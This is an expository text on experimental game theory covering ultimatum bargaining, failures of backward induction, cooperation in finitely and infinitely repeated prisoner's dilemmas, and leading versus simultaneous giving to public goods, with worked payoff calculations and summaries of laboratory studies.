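In the ultimatum game, the responder only has to choose between the offer and nothing, so a refusal can't come from a failure to reason backward. Werner Güth, Rolf Schmittberger and Bernd Schwarze ran the first experiment on it in 1982. In the many experiments since, proposers have typically offered 40 to 50 percent of the sum, and responders have refused offers below 20 percent about half the time, evidently because they care about more than their own money.

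A generous offer is harder to interpret, because a selfish proposer may make one for fear of refusal. Suppose the players divide $10, and responders accept $1 with probability 0.3, $3 with probability 0.7, $4 with probability 0.9 and $5 for certain. On average, the proposer keeps $2.70 by offering $1, $4.90 by offering $3, $5.40 by offering $4 and $5 by offering $5. A selfish proposer who knows these probabilities therefore offers $4. Proposers usually give much less when the responder cannot refuse, which suggests that fear of refusal explains a good part of their generosity.

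Longer bargaining games require more calculation. *Detecting Failures of Backward Induction* (Johnson, Camerer and colleagues, 2002) reports an experiment in which two players bargained for up to three rounds over a pie that began at $5 and halved after each refusal. Player 1 made the first and third offers. In the third round, player 1 could keep the remaining $1.25. In the second round, player 2 therefore had to offer player 1 $1.25 of the $2.50 and could keep the other $1.25. In the first round, player 1 therefore had to offer player 2 $1.25 and could keep $3.75.

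The average first offer was $2.11. The experimenters then changed one thing at a time, as the working-paper version, *Detecting Failures of Backward Induction*, reports:

| Opponent and preparation | Average offer |
| --- | --- |
| Another person | $2.11 |
| A computer that players knew to follow the subgame-perfect strategy | $1.84 |
| The same computer, after a lesson in backward induction | $1.22 |
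| Subgame-perfect prediction | $1.25 |

The computer has no feelings to consider and never makes mistakes, so playing against it, as in the second row, removes both concern for the opponent and doubt about the opponent's reasoning. This change lowered offers by only $0.27, and the lesson lowered them by another $0.62. Roughly 70 percent of the total $0.86 excess over the prediction came from players not having worked out the answer. Players may also have taken the lesson as a hint about what the experimenters wanted to see, which would make this share too high.

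A record of what players looked at supports the explanation. The computer screen hid the size of the pie in each round until a player chose to uncover it. Some of the same researchers had already used this method in *Cognition and framing in sequential bargaining for gains and losses*. Someone solving the game backward has to study the last pie first. Untrained players concentrated on the early rounds and did not look at the amounts in this order or for long enough. After the lesson, both their searches and their offers changed.

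When trained players bargained with untrained ones, offers ended up about halfway between $1.25 and $2.11. Evidently the solution was not the best offer even for players who knew it, since an untrained opponent might refuse it.

In a game with a single offer, an analyst should replace the rule "accept anything" with estimated acceptance rates, then find the offer that maximizes the proposer's expected payoff. In a game with several rounds, untrained players are likely to treat the first pie almost as if it were the only one, so changing the size of later pies will affect their offers less than theory predicts.

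### Cooperation that must end and cooperation that may go on

In a prisoner's dilemma with a known last round, subgame perfection predicts no cooperation, whatever the payoffs and the length of the game. In *Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel (2017) reanalyzed earlier experiments, added a new one, and found that both the payoffs and the length strongly affect how much people cooperate at first.

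We can see why by comparing two plans in Ray's prisoner's dilemma, where both players get 2 if they cooperate and 1 if they defect, and a player who defects alone gets 3 while the other gets 0. The first plan is to cooperate until the other player defects, and the second is to defect always. Against a player who always defects, the cooperative plan earns 1 less than defecting, because of the first round. Against a player who also follows the cooperative plan, its advantage over defecting grows with the length of the game. Over ten rounds, the cooperative plan is better if the chance of meeting such a player is above 1/9. Over four rounds, the chance has to be above 1/3. Over two rounds, the cooperative plan is not strictly better even if the other player is certain to follow it too.

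Embrey and colleagues found that this required chance explains much of the difference in early cooperation between experiments. The required chance measures how much doubt a player can tolerate before defecting becomes better.

With experience, people play more as the theory predicts, but the change is slow. They learn to cooperate until a certain round and defect from then on. As they play more games with new partners, the first defection comes earlier, because each player tries to defect just before the other does. Average cooperation can still rise for a while, because more pairs establish cooperation in the first place. This helps explain why earlier researchers disagreed about whether experience reduces cooperation. Simulations of how the players learned suggest that it could take far longer than any laboratory session for defection to spread back to the first round.

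Reputation also affects how people play. In *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (1993), James Andreoni and John Miller varied whether players could build a reputation and how likely they thought their opponent was to be altruistic or irrational. The players' responses strongly supported the sequential-equilibrium model of the four economists who explained the chain-store paradox.

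When the game continues with probability δ after each round, theory allows cooperation but does not guarantee it. In the same prisoner's dilemma, the threat of permanent defection can sustain cooperation if δ is at least 1/2. The chance of meeting a cooperator that makes the cooperative plan better than constant defection is now (1 − δ)/δ:

| Chance of another round | Expected number of later rounds | Chance of a cooperator that a player needs |
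| --- | --- | --- |
| 1/2 | 1 | 100 percent |
| 2/3 | 2 | 50 percent |
| 3/4 | 3 | 33 percent |
| 9/10 | 9 | 11 percent |

Cooperation is an equilibrium in every row, but in the first row any doubt that the opponent will cooperate makes defecting better. A common standard is risk dominance, which requires cooperating to be the better plan even against an opponent who is equally likely to follow either plan. Here, that means δ must be at least 2/3.

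In *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (2011), Pedro Dal Bó and Guillaume Fréchette had people play many such games, varying δ and the payoff from mutual cooperation. Cooperation fell to low levels with experience when it could not be an equilibrium, and often stayed low even when it could. It became common only under stricter conditions, and not always even when it was risk dominant. Players cooperated more when δ was higher, as the theory suggests.

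Persistent defection in a repeated prisoner's dilemma is hard to interpret. *Facing the Grim Truth* points out that a person who always defects may be making a mistake, but may also dislike risk or expect the opponent to defect. In the study, people play against robots, which rules out some of these explanations.

An analyst should therefore calculate the required chance in both kinds of game before looking at the equilibrium set. If it is well below one half, players will probably start cooperating. If they know which round is the last, cooperation will then break down toward the end, and earlier among people who have played often. If the required chance is close to 100 percent, defection is the better forecast, even where the folk theorem permits cooperation.

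### Giving first or giving together

Giving first to a public good, such as a park that everyone can use, is like being the first firm to choose its output. Hal Varian predicted in 1994 that total contributions are no higher when one person gives first than when everyone gives at once.

Suppose two people have 12 each, and each one's payoff is the amount he or she keeps multiplied by the total that both give. If they choose at the same time, each gives 4 in equilibrium, so the total is 8 and each gets 8 × 8 = 64. If person 1 chooses first, he or she gives nothing, because any gift would lower person 1's payoff once person 2 responds. Person 2's best response is to give 6, so the total falls to 6. Person 1 then gets 12 × 6 = 72 and person 2 gets 6 × 6 = 36.

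This advantage is fragile because a slight willingness to punish by person 2 is enough to change what person 1 should do. If person 2 responded to a gift of nothing by giving 5 instead of 6, person 2 would lose only 1, but person 1's payoff would drop from 72 to 60. Person 1 would then do better to give 4, and person 2's best response would be to give 4 as well.

Followers do punish in this way. *Simultaneous and Sequential Provision under Endowment Heterogeneity* (Zhao, Shen and colleagues, 2026) summarizes an experiment by Simon Gächter and co-authors. As Varian predicted, total giving was no higher when one player gave first. But leaders rarely gained the predicted advantage, because followers often responded to small gifts by cutting their own. Followers in the duopoly experiment with a partly hidden leader treated greedy leaders in much the same way.

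In October 2026, Zhao and colleagues extended the comparison to groups of three with unequal means, in which the richest member gave first and the other two then gave simultaneously. The researchers varied how wealth was distributed while keeping the group's total fixed, and compared each arrangement with one in which all three gave at once. This let them examine both how much the group gave and who bore the cost. In earlier experiments they review, inequality tended to reduce contributions when everyone gave at once, and the poor often gave a larger share of their money than the rich.

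Leading raises contributions more when the leader knows something that the others don't. In an experiment by Jan Potters and co-authors, each unit given to the public good returned 0, 0.75 or 1.5 to each of two players, with equal probability. Moving in sequence rather than at the same time significantly raised contributions when only the leader knew the return, but not when both players knew it.

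Selfish players would behave this way too. With a return of 0.75, giving a unit alone loses 0.25, so nobody gives if both know the return. But suppose only the leader knows it, and the follower copies the leader. At a return of 0.75, the leader then gets 1.5 by giving a unit and 1 by keeping it, and so gives when the return is either 0.75 or 1.5. A follower who sees a gift expects a return of 1.125, which is more than the 1 from keeping the unit, so copying is worthwhile.

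The predicted effect of an early gift therefore depends on whether followers can learn anything from it about the project's value. If they can, the standard model already predicts that leading can raise contributions. Otherwise, an analyst should keep Varian's ranking as a first guess for the total, but use observed responses to small gifts to predict what the leader will give. That ranking can fail when a project needs a minimum amount to go ahead. In that setting, Hans-Theo Normann and Holger Rau found that giving in sequence raised both contributions and payoffs, although followers often punished leaders who gave less than half of the minimum.
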